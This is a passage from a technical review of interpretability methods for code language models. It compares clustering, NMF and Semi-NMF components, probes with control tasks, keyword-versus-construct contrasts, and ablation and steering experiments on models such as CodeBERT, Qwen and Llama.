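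The researchers reported an average of 0.288 and concluded that the clusters are robust. This average includes three entries for fine-tuned models, two of which are exactly zero. The scores for the eleven code changes average 0.312. One of those changes, a kind of identifier substitution, also scored zero, possibly because it left the programs unchanged. Without it, the average is 0.343.

It is also unclear how much of the index comes from the changes to the code. K-means results depend on the starting points, and the researchers did not report how much the clusters differ between two runs on the same programs. Renaming would have had little effect if two such runs had an index of 0.25, but would have moved about a fifth of the tokens if they had an index near zero.

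### What the discarded tokens hide

The researchers discarded very frequent tokens, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because they formed large, uninformative clusters. They also dropped any cluster of more than 15,000 tokens. This makes the remaining clusters easier to read but removes much of the evidence about loops and functions. In Java and C++, braces mark where these constructs begin and end, and semicolons separate the parts of a counting loop's header. Without these tokens, the clusters can't show whether a model represents a loop's opening brace differently from a method's.

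The word `for` may be missing too. In a sample of 30,000 snippets, a token exceeds the limit if it occurs more than once per two snippets on average, as `for` probably does in solutions to programming problems. In a sample of 4,000, it would have to occur nearly four times per snippet.

Sampling common tokens would lose less information than removing them. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept 20 random occurrences of each word so that common words could not dominate. A study of code could use a higher limit, such as 2,000 opening braces from many kinds of construct.

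Yu and colleagues also propose an alternative to k-means. A small network encodes each hidden state, replaces the result with the nearest vector from a learned list, and uses that vector to approximate the original hidden state. Tokens with the same nearest vector form a group. For 500,000 tokens, this took about nine minutes and 2.5 GB of memory, compared with seven minutes and 17.5 GB for k-means. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of tokens, needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples.

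The new groups were also at least competitive in quality. When Yu and colleagues removed a group's direction from the hidden state that determines a prediction, the model's confidence changed more on average than it did for groups from either kind of clustering. All their tests used movie reviews, online comments and news articles, so the method's only advantage for code so far is that it could handle a large corpus with little computation.

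### One cluster per token or several components

We can write k-means in the same form as NMF, *V* ≈ *WH*. The columns of *W* are the cluster centres, which can contain negative numbers when the data do. Each column of *H* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because each token belongs to exactly one cluster. NMF instead allows a token to have several non-zero coefficients of different sizes.

This difference matters most for nested constructs. For example, five kinds of token, such as names and numbers, might each occur in a loop header, in a loop body or outside loops. An additive method could describe them with eight components, five for the kinds and three for the places. K-means would need 15 clusters, one for each combination. With fewer clusters, it would tend to separate tokens by whichever distinction affects the hidden states more, probably the kind of token. So if k-means finds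 no loop-body cluster, that is weak evidence that NMF could not find a loop-body component.

The positive findings carry over to NMF better, but only in part. If access modifiers form a compact cluster across thousands of programs, the hidden states must distinguish them from other tokens. NMF could plausibly find the same distinction in feed-forward activations, but these are different data from hidden states, and factorising one program into ten components uses far less data and produces far fewer groups than dividing a corpus into 350 clusters. The scoring method carries over completely, because an analyst can fix a component's neuron weights, calculate its coefficients on parsed programs and report precision and recall.

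### How far spelling explains the agreement

Repeated spellings can also inflate these scores, because a cluster that contains only occurrences of `return` has perfect precision for whatever label the parser gives that word.

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, measured this effect with simple classifiers that predict the class of a Java token from hidden states. The classifier for CodeBERT reached 99% accuracy. As a control, they assigned a random class to each distinct token, so that every `=` might be labelled a string. A classifier can learn these random classes only by memorising tokens, and it still reached 77% accuracy.

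They then removed tokens whose class never varies, such as brackets and the equals sign, and kept six classes: identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, types and numbers. Accuracy fell to 86%, but the control fell much further, to 15%, which is about chance for six classes. The gap between the real and random labels grew from 22 to 71 percentage points. CodeBERT's hidden states therefore do contain information about these classes, but that information accounted for far less of the original 99% accuracy than it first appeared.

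This information may come from the input token vectors. On GraphCodeBERT, a classifier that used only the input to the first block was 88.5% accurate, compared with 88.4% for one that used every layer. On UniXcoder, the input-only classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 84.0% for the one that used every layer. An access-modifier cluster in a late layer could therefore come from the trained token vectors alone, with nothing added by the surrounding code. The random copies that keep these vectors, described in the previous section, would test this.

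Some single values in the hidden state matched a class well. In a version of the code generator CodeGPT trained on Python, the five tokens that most activated one value were all numbers. Other values mixed classes, such as one in GraphCodeBERT's fifth layer that was most active on `boolean`, `CUSTOM`, `static`, "default" and "gzip", which include a type and a modifier. Sharma and colleagues found many different small sets of values that predicted the classes about as well as the full hidden state. This supports looking for groups of values, but suggests that a class may have no single correct group.

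### Early, middle and late layers

An analyst using NMF to find a construct has to decide which blocks to include. Early work on this question looked at feed-forward activations, as Ecco does. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, studied CodeGen and PolyCoder, two text generators with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. For every feed-forward neuron, they collected the 50 pieces of code that activated it most. Each model has 327,680 of these neurons, too many to inspect individually, so they used search patterns to find neurons related to chosen topics and then inspected a sample from each layer.

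Neurons in the first layers mostly responded to particular words, such as `frame` or `runtime`, while later ones responded to broader topics. For example, a neuron in layer 14 of CodeGen was active on several mathematical functions and on a comment that contained an equation. The boundary was not sharp, since a neuron in layer 8 of PolyCoder already responded to different ways of reporting errors. Some later neurons responded to code with no common theme.

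One neuron near the end of PolyCoder appeared to respond to loops in Java. The three published examples are a `for` loop over a list, part of a counting loop and a `while` loop, so the neuron doesn't depend on one keyword. But all three end with a closing bracket and an opening brace, as an `if` statement or a method header can. Haider and colleagues did not report how often the neuron was active on those, or count how many loops it missed.

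Code Concept Analysis found a similar trend in hidden states. Clusters based on spelling were most common in the lower layers, and agreement with syntax labels was highest in the early and middle layers. Agreement then levelled off or fell slightly, except in UniXcoder, where it dropped sharply. That drop may explain why so few of UniXcoder's final-layer clusters had a label, even though its training used syntax trees.

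*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* trained a classifier at each layer of larger models to predict a token's type in the syntax tree. Accuracy was highest in the first layers, fell to its lowest around layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and rose again towards the end. The average hidden state of a function changed least in the middle layers when the researchers renamed its variables or replaced it with a solution in another language. They call these middle layers concept layers (8–15 in Llama and 31–43 in Qwen). They did not use a random-label control, so part of the high accuracy in the first layers may come from the tokens' spelling.

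In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted the hidden states of CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B into predicted words while the models translated programs between languages. The probability of keywords was almost zero in the first half of the layers and rose sharply from about layer 15. This need not contradict the finding that keywords belong to early layers, because the method shows which words a hidden state predicts as output, whereas Haider's examples show which input activates a neuron. A model can recognise `for` in its input in an early layer and still not predict it as output until a later one.

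Kargaran and colleagues give an example in which the model translates a Java loop into Rust. Its intermediate predictions included "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language but describe what the loop does. This suggests that the model represents something more general than a keyword between the Java input and the Rust output. The researchers also found that most neurons with a preference for one or two languages were in the lowest layers, while those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the last three.

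CodeBERT has only 12 layers and doesn't write continuations, so these layer numbers don't transfer to it. The general pattern is still a reason not to combine all of CodeBERT's blocks in one table. A component for `public` is most likely to come from early blocks, and a component that covers loops with different keywords is more likely to appear later. Factorising early, middle and late blocks separately would test this.

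### Loop counters and other variable roles

A parser can identify `i` as a name, but not as a loop counter. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses program analysis to find variables' roles automatically in a corpus of 126,926 C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby files. It distinguishes eleven roles. A "stepper" moves through predictable values, as a loop counter does, while a "gatherer" accumulates values, as `total` does in the method that sums an array.

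They tested five language models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on pairs of similar variables where only one had the role. Classifiers using the full hidden state achieved an average precision of 0.90, against 0.50 for uninformative scores (average precision combines precision at all levels of recall). The best single SAE feature for each role achieved only 0.72. Combining 64 features closed much of the gap, so the information is spread over many features. If NMF behaves similarly, a single component for loop counters would miss many of them or include many other variables.

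The individual features were also broader than the roles. One that matched steppers in a Gemma model was described as "loop variables and iterators", but it was also active on an English sentence about counting colours. Recovery of steppers varied by language. A classifier had a 97% chance of ranking a stepper above a non-stepper in Python, but only a 68% chance in JavaScript.

When Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role, the full classifiers usually scored the edited version lower than the original. They still accepted 68–71% of the edited versions as examples of the role, so good ranking did not guarantee good detection. An NMF component could likewise be stronger on real loop counters than on other variables but exceed the threshold on both.

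### Which constructs the methods recover

| How often | Constructs | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Access modifiers, operators, names, numbers and strings | Spelling or the input vectors may be enough |
| Partly | Loop headers with different keywords, loop counters | Few examples, or many false positives |
| Rarely | Loop bodies and whole functions as spans | Almost no study has looked for them in a way that could succeed |

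The last row is partly a result of how researchers designed their tests. Code Concept Analysis labelled single tokens, discarded braces and allowed only one cluster per token, all of which make a span harder to detect. A fair test would label every token by the loops and functions that contain it, keep a sample of the punctuation, and allow components to overlap. NMF already allows overlap, so applying it to a parsed corpus would tell us more about spans than another round of clustering.

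## Controlled contrasts between a construct and its keyword

In ordinary code, the word `for` and a loop nearly always occur together. A component that is active on `for` may therefore detect the loop or only the word, and a corpus score can hardly tell which. The two come apart in a few lines of Python:

```python
for price in prices:
    total += price
# wait for the server
msg = "wait for the server"
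```

A component for the word `for` should be active on it in the loop, the comment and the string, whereas a component for the loop should be active only in the first line.

Two further programs help to rule out other explanations. A `while` loop is a loop without the word `for`, so it separates a component for loops in general from one for `for` loops. An `if` statement has neither the word nor a loop. If the component is active on `if` too, it may mark any keyword in running code, which would also explain why it is inactive in comments and strings.

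### The concept fraction

Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, built a method on this contrast in May 2026 and tried it on a small transformer trained on Python. In July, Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, extended it to Rust and to two larger code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The July study covers 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs whose keyword can also appear outside its grammatical role. The Python list includes 34 built-in names, such as `print` and `len`. The method has four steps:

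1. Write programs that contain the construct and vary everything else, with 50 versions for each construct in each context. For a `for` loop, the contexts are the built-ins it occurs with, such as a list or a range.
2. Write other programs in which the keyword appears only in a string, in a comment or inside a variable name.
3. Run the model on each program and record the output of every feed-forward part at the last token. Count a value as active if its size, ignoring the sign, exceeds 0.5.
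4. Find the set *A* of values that are active for the construct in every context, and the set *B* of values that are active for the bare keyword.

The concept fraction is the share of *A* that is not in *B*:

concept fraction = |*A* \ *B*| / |*A*|

If 50 values are active for the loop and 40 of them are also active for the bare word, the concept fraction is 10 / 50 = 0.2.

Wilam calls these values neurons, but they are what the feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state, not the feed-forward activations that NMF factorises.

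### Results for Python and Rust

The table gives the mean concept fraction for each group. "Modular" keywords, such as `import`, `break` and `pass` in Python, form complete statements without a nested body. The control-flow group includes function and class definitions as well as loops and conditionals.

| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
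| Modular keywords | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Control flow and other constructs with bodies | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Built-ins (in Rust, types and similar objects) | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

For Python control flow in Qwen, about 91% of the values that were active for the construct were also active for the bare keyword. Some of these shared values may be active on almost any program, rather than detecting the keyword specifically. Wilam notes that nearly all values pass the threshold in Qwen's late layers, which would lower the concept fraction. Testing a third set of programs, with neither the construct nor the keyword, would identify such values.

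The two models ranked the constructs similarly. The Spearman correlation between their rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get neurons of their own. However, both models processed the same kinds of artificial programs. If the programs for some constructs differ more from their keyword-only counterparts, those constructs would have higher fractions in both models. Testing untrained copies of the models could show how much of the agreement comes from the programs.

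The construct-specific values were most common at different depths in different models. In Qwen, the concept fraction peaked around layer 19 of 28 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, whereas in DeepSeek it peaked at layers 6–7 of 32 for both languages. These results are little help in predicting which of CodeBERT's blocks to factorise.

The mean concept fraction was higher for Rust than for Python, at 0.215 against 0.074 in Qwen and 0.201 against 0.097 in DeepSeek. The Rust value was 5.1 times the Python value for `for` and 4.4 times for `if`. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which supposedly makes these keywords less ambiguous. This explanation is doubtful for `for`, because Rust also uses the word in declarations such as `impl Display for Point`. The overall gap depends heavily on built-ins, which in Qwen scored eight times as high in Rust as in Python. Modular keywords scored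 slightly lower in Rust.

Wilam also measured whether equivalent constructs in the two languages share construct-specific values, which is relevant to the C++ and Python loop components in *TASTY*. For loops, the overlap was 34% of the smaller set in Qwen and 53% in DeepSeek. For function definitions, it was 4% and 15%. Wilam counted anything above 10% as sharing, without comparing it with the overlap expected by chance. Even so, the higher overlap for loops suggests that a common loop pattern is more plausible than a common function pattern.

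### Ablation and probes

To test whether the construct-specific values matter, Wilam set them to zero in one layer of Qwen at a time. Wilam then measured how much the log-probability of a target token changed on Python programs with the construct, relative to programs with only the keyword. A negative number means the removal hurt the prediction more on programs with the construct. As a control, Wilam set the same number of randomly chosen values to zero.

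| Construct | Values removed | Effect | Effect of random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` as clear successes, function definitions and `for` as marginal, and `break` as a failure. Constructs with fewer than about 20 specific values showed no measurable effect.

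These effects are small. The `for` result corresponds to a relative drop in probability of about 1.5%, and the `import` result to about 5%. Random removal shifted the outcome by as much as 0.066, more than any of the targeted removals. Wilam gives only one random result per construct, so we can't tell how often random sets would match the targeted ones. Reporting each construct at the layer with the largest effect also favours positive results.

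Wilam then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to distinguish programs that contain a construct from programs that contain only its keyword. The probes were 97.6–99.7% accurate at every layer of Qwen, even for constructs where ablation had no effect. Wilam's explanation is that much of the information lies in values below the threshold.

The high accuracy in the earliest layers also suggests a simpler explanation. In the May study, the keyword-only programs for `break` included `x = 42 # break` and `{"break": True}`, which end with the keyword and a bracket respectively, whereas a program with a loop may end inside the loop's body. If the July programs were similar, a probe that reads the last token could often tell the two sets apart by their punctuation.

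### The threshold and the last token

Wilam tried thresholds of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 on the larger models and used 0.5 because differences between constructs appeared there. At 0.001 almost every value was active, and at 0.1 the concept fractions were near zero. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for the typical size of the values, which can differ between layers and between models. This could explain part of the disagreement about where the peak lies.

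A high fraction can come from very few values. In the May study, the concept fraction for modular keywords reached 62.5% in the best layer at the strictest threshold, but this was 10 of 16 values, summed over six constructs. The study also describes its 1,276 pairs of construct and built-in as every combination of 43 constructs and 63 built-ins, but that would be 2,709 pairs, so it is unclear which combinations the programs covered.

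Recording only the last token makes sense for models that process text from left to right, because only later tokens can carry information about the whole loop. But it doesn't show where in the program the construct has its effect. The results would be more convincing if other researchers reproduced them on more models. Wilam has made this easier by releasing the code and data.

### Variable roles, which have no keyword

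A loop counter and a running total can both appear to the left of `+=`, and they can be told apart only from the rest of the program. The October 2026 study by Vasson and colleagues used two contrasts to test whether models represent such roles.

In one contrast, the edits mentioned earlier removed a variable's role, changing the behaviour but keeping the name. Across 1,698 pairs and five models, probes on the hidden state scored the original above the edited version 81–88% of the time. A classifier that used only the characters of the preceding code did so 75% of the time, so the hidden states added 6 to 13 percentage points over simple text patterns.

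The other contrast gave the variables neutral names but kept their behaviour. A probe still ranked a variable with the role above one without it about 88% of the time, a drop of only 0.6–1.7 percentage points. A classifier that used only the name fell from 60% to 49%, which is chance level.

Where the researchers recorded the hidden state mattered more than the name. Probes scored the original program higher in only 50–59% of the edited pairs at the variable itself, compared with 79–92% at the end of the statement. Unlike CodeBERT, which processes text in both directions, the five models process it from left to right, so at the first `i` in `i = i + 1` they have not yet processed the rest of the line.

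The automatic role labels miss many steppers. In a sample of 660 variables, a human annotator agreed with 96% of the stepper labels, but the automatic analysis had found only 58% of the steppers that the annotator identified. Some of the variables labelled as non-steppers in the tests were therefore probably steppers, which would make the probes look worse than they are.

### Recovering the syntax tree

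Earlier research had already found that hidden states contain much more than keywords. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, trained a probe to rebuild the whole syntax tree from the hidden states of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and other models. The probe multiplies each token's hidden state *h* by a learned matrix *B* and calculates the squared distance between neighbouring tokens:

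*d*ᵢ = ‖*Bh*ᵢ₋₁ − *Bh*ᵢ‖²

Training makes the distance between two neighbours large when they belong to different large units, such as separate statements, and small when they belong to the same small unit. Cutting the program at the largest distance, then cutting each piece the same way, produces a tree. The probe labels each branching point from the difference between the two hidden states.

The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, over all units in the tree. A unit counts as correct only if its type, first token and last token are all right. The score therefore tests spans as well as types, since a loop with the wrong last token counts as an error.

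| Hidden states from | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token vectors only | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same token vectors followed by random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Token identity accounts for about half of CodeBERT's score. The rest depends on trained layers, and the best results came from layers 4 and 5 of 12. In Python, however, RoBERTa achieved about four fifths of CodeBERT's improvement over random layers, so most of this information does not require training on code. The scores also average over every kind of unit, so we can't tell how well the probe recovered loops or functions.

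These results make it more plausible that NMF could find spans, but don't show that it would. The probe learned from 20,000 labelled programs per language, while NMF uses no labels. Syntax also occupied only about 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions, and a factorisation that minimises squared error may use its components for stronger patterns unrelated to syntax.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. Hernández López and colleagues addressed this with the two baselines in the table. The other common safeguard is a control task with random labels, which Sharma and colleagues used for Java tokens. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

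On English parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it could memorise 92.8% of the random ones. Researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason.

Alammar reported selectivity for BERT's feed-forward activations, the kind that NMF factorises. Accuracy on parts of speech was similar in the first and last blocks, at 90.5% and 87.9%, but selectivity rose from 9.1 to 36.5 points. Word identity was therefore much easier to recover in the first block. A component from an early block of CodeBERT is probably also more likely to follow spelling than one from a later block.

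*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although real labels distinguish the noun from the verb. The best strategy on the control task is therefore pure memorisation. High selectivity rules out memorised spelling as the whole explanation, but it does not directly test whether a model distinguishes `for` in a loop from `for` in a comment. That test requires examples with the same word in both places.

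### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe has its own weights, so it can use any pattern in the hidden state that correlates with a label, whether or not later layers use that pattern. Suppose a model tracks indentation to predict the spaces at the start of the next line. Loop bodies are indented, so a probe could often identify them from this information, even if the model treated them the same as `if` bodies. In tests on artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover, with high accuracy, properties that the model's task did not require.

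Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for a link between probe accuracy and behaviour in 32 language models. They trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences, then tested how often each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Over the full set of pairs, probe accuracy explained at most about 5% of the differences between models on this test, and the relationship was not statistically significant. On particularly difficult pairs, whether the probe found the crucial grammatical link matched whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence only 40–60% of the time.

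A gap can also appear within a single model. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person leaving is John, although Mary is nearer to the verb. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found that Qwen3-14B chose the correct paraphrase for 58% of such sentences, while the best probe identified the right person in all of them. The test had only 24 such sentences, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best layer makes the probe's score optimistic.

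Testing whether a model uses information requires removing that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method for this, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes in four steps: confirm that the information is present, remove it and check whether performance drops, compare the drop with the one caused by removing random information, and restore the information to see whether performance recovers. Wilam's ablation included the removal and the random comparison but not the restoration.

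### Applying the contrast to an NMF component

An analyst can run the same contrast on a supposed loop component by keeping its neuron weights fixed and calculating its coefficients on new programs. The coefficients vary continuously and NMF gives one for every token, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which neurons are active or rely on the last token.

The keyword `for` should be the same token in each context. In CodeBERT, a loop's `for` indented with spaces has the same token as a `for` that follows a space in a comment. The keyword should also appear at similar positions in the text, so that a component that responds to position can't pass the test.

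Suppose the average coefficients on the keyword, scaled so that `for` in a loop has the value 1, are as follows for three invented components:

| Keyword and context | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` in a loop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `for` in a comment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `for` in a string | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `while` in a loop | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| `if` in a conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
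| Likely reading | The word `for` | Loops | Keywords in code |

A simple counterpart to the concept fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the average coefficient on the bare word to the coefficient in loops. This gives 0.1 for component A and 0.9 for both B and C. B and C differ only on the `if` statement, so an analyst who compared loops only with comments and strings could mistake a general keyword component for a loop detector. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy that keeps CodeBERT's token and position vectors would show how much of the contrast arises without trained layers.

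New contexts are a particular problem for NMF. If the original program had no comments or strings, none of its components describes them. The calculation still finds the best combination of the existing components, so the loop component may receive a high coefficient only because no other component fits. The analyst should check the reconstruction error on each keyword and disregard the coefficients where the error is large. Alternatively, the analyst can factorise all the contexts together in one table, though this may change the component under test.

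Loop bodies need a different pair of programs because no keyword marks their tokens. The line `total += price` can appear with the same indentation under `for price in prices:` or `if price in prices:`. A component for loop bodies should have higher coefficients on that line under `for`, and the difference should remain when `while` replaces `for` and other statements replace the line. For functions, the analyst can compare the same statements inside a function and inside a top-level `if` block, which keeps the indentation equal.

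## Interventions: do the components change what the model does?

A component can pass every contrast in the previous section and still have no effect on the model's output. As mentioned earlier, multiplying its neuron weights *w* by the second feed-forward matrix, W₂, gives the direction in which it pushes the hidden state:

*f* = W₂*w*.

Suppose a loop component consists of two neurons with equal weights, and the hidden state has only two dimensions. If the first neuron's column in W₂ is (1, 0) and the second's is (−1, 0), their contributions cancel and *f* is zero. The component is active on every loop and shows up clearly in the shading, but later blocks receive nothing from it. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model. More plausibly, *f* is very small or points in a direction that later blocks hardly use.

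To find out, researchers intervene: they change the component while the model runs and compare the output with that of a normal run.

### Removing a component or adding more of it

Ablation removes a component. If the component has coefficient *c* on a token, ablation replaces the token's activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − *cw*,

and the block then adds *cf* less to the hidden state. Steering does the opposite. It adds *sw* to the activations, or *sf* to the hidden state, where the researcher chooses the strength *s*.

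Subtracting only *cw* matters because a factorisation never reproduces the activations exactly. Rebuilding the activations from the other components instead would also delete everything the factorisation missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping this remainder when editing SAE features, but point out that the edited activations may still be unlike any that occur naturally. In CodeBERT, for example, subtracting 1 from a neuron whose activation is 0 gives −1, which GELU can never produce.

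Both interventions can give misleading results. Ablation can miss a component that the model uses, because another part of the model may supply the same information. Steering can also succeed with a component that plays no part in the model's own computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case of such steering, published by Makelov and colleagues in 2024. A small invented example shows how this can happen.

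Intervening along a direction can change the output even when no information about loops normally reaches the output through that direction. Suppose the hidden state has two values. The first is 1 in loops and 0 elsewhere, but no later block uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 unless we intervene. A loop token's state, (1, 0), has a value of 1/√2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. If we give a non-loop token, (0, 0), the same value along this direction, its state becomes (½, ½). The second value is now ½, so the output changes as if the model had detected a loop.

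### Semi-NMF on general language models

The closest evidence on factorised feed-forward activations comes from Shafran and colleagues, who applied Semi-NMF to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. For their main data set, a language model wrote only ten English sentences about each of 20 concepts from a public catalogue of SAE features. They factorised one layer at a time into 100 to 400 components and kept only the largest 1% of each component's neuron weights (5% in GPT-2). In Llama, this leaves each component with about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

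They first tested whether components respond to the concepts that their strongest tokens suggest:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the tokens with the highest coefficients and writes a one-sentence description.
2. From the description, it writes five sentences that fit and five on unrelated topics.
3. The researchers run each sentence through the model, calculate the cosine similarity between the component and every token's activations, and keep the highest value in the sentence.
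4. They average these values over each set of sentences and calculate

score = log (average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences).

Averages of 0.3 and 0.1 would give a score of log 3, or about 1.1. More than 75% of the components scored above zero, which is clearly better than chance, since a component unrelated to its description should do so about half the time. The scores were similar to or better than those of large public SAEs.

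It is also a much easier test than the keyword contrasts, because the unrelated sentences contain neither the concept nor its typical words. One published component responds to the word "resonate" and can pass just by detecting that word.

### Steering the models' output

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the components affect what Llama and Gemma write. They gave each model the opening "I think that" and steered it with one component at a time. They adjusted the steering strength to reach each of seven target values of KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Because a component may suppress a concept instead of promoting it, they also steered in the opposite direction. They generated eight continuations for each setting, which gave 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 texts per component.

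GPT-4o-mini gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the described concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a text that keeps repeating the right word scores badly. Each component received the score of its best setting.

The researchers compared 100 Semi-NMF components per layer with three alternatives:

- 100 random features from large public SAEs;
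- small SAEs with 100 features, trained on the same sentences as Semi-NMF;
- difference-in-means, which subtracts the average representation of 72 sentences without a concept from the average of 72 sentences with it.

Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which has the advantage of labelled examples.

The SAE comparison may favour Semi-NMF somewhat. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the small SAEs were hard to train on so little text. The features from the large SAEs were a random sample, whereas the Semi-NMF components came from sentences written to illustrate concepts that already had names.

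The absolute scores were also low. In Llama, the average Semi-NMF component scored between 0.10 and 0.45 out of a possible 2, depending on the layer. The standard deviation was often about as large as the average, so some components steered well and many had almost no effect.

The layers also ranked differently on detection and steering. Llama's first layer had the highest average detection score of the six layers reported, 2.99, but the lowest steering score, 0.10. The last layer had the lowest detection score, 0.48, but a steering score of 0.31. Much of the first layer's low steering score comes from lost fluency, since a change there passes through the whole model. Even so, a component that clearly tracks something in the input may be a poor way to control the output.

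In later layers, the two tests used different descriptions of the component. For steering, GPT-4o-mini based its description on the words that the component's direction *f* makes more or less likely, not on the tokens on which the component is active. This is a sensible way to predict what steering will do, but a good steering score in a later layer confirms only the component's effect on the output, not the label based on its input. For example, a component that is active on loops could promote closing brackets and score well because it steers the model towards them.

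The automatic judge adds further uncertainty. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which is reassuring for averages over 100 components but less so for any single component's score.

Starting the factorisation from random values gave similar steering scores to two more careful ways of choosing the starting values, between 0.41 and 0.47 in layer 23. These scores are averages, so we cannot tell from them whether the runs found the same components. Keeping 10% of the neuron weights instead of 1% reduced the layer 23 score from 0.45 to 0.34, which suggests that small neuron groups are better for steering.

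### Neurons for days of the week

In the most informative experiment, Shafran and colleagues used sentences about dates and times to find a component for each day of the week, then compared the components' strongest neurons. All seven components shared a set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. The Saturday and Sunday components shared more neurons with each other than with the other five.

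They then amplified each of these groups separately in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that", and measured how the logit of each day's name changed. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts the scores into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
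| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Common to all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered that of "Tuesday" by 0.8, which multiplied the odds of Monday over Tuesday by about 16. Amplifying the common neurons raised the logits of all seven days by similar amounts, so it mainly made the model more likely to name a day, without much effect on which one.

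In two small exceptions to the pattern, Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's also raised "Sunday". The published table covers only names of days, so it does not show whether the common neurons also promote months or other words about time.

This experiment is a good model for work on code because we can use it to test a separate prediction for each part of a component. If `for` loops and `while` loops had components with a common core, amplifying the core should make both keywords more likely, and amplifying the remaining neurons of one component should favour one keyword over the other. The same approach could help with nested constructs, where NMF can mix some of a method's pattern into the component for a loop inside it. Intervening on the two groups of neurons separately could show which group causes an effect on loops.

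### From Python and JavaScript to "programming"

Shafran and colleagues also looked for hierarchies by factorising the components themselves, for example reducing 400 components to 200, then 100, then 50. Components for related concepts tended to merge into broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, components for single days of the week merged into groups such as "weekend" and then into one for days in general.

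Their introduction gives an example in which components for JavaScript and Python combine into one for programming. The example concerns whole languages, not constructs such as loops or access modifiers. The Python component could respond to the language's name in English prose, and the programming component to technical vocabulary.

To test whether the merged components have the expected effects, the researchers steered Llama and Gemma with broader "parent" components and with the narrower "children" that feed into them. They checked how many of the ten words each child promoted most were among its parent's top 50. The average was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen parents. The hierarchy therefore reflects the components' effects on the output as well as the neurons they share. But more than half of the children's top words were missing from the parents'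 lists, so a parent is not simply the sum of its children.

The detection and steering benchmarks used fewer than 500 components, a limit that Shafran and colleagues acknowledge. Large SAEs have tens of thousands of features, and it is unknown whether Semi-NMF would keep its advantage at that size. This limit hardly matters for a single program, because an analyst would use far fewer components.

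### Semi-NMF as a baseline for image models

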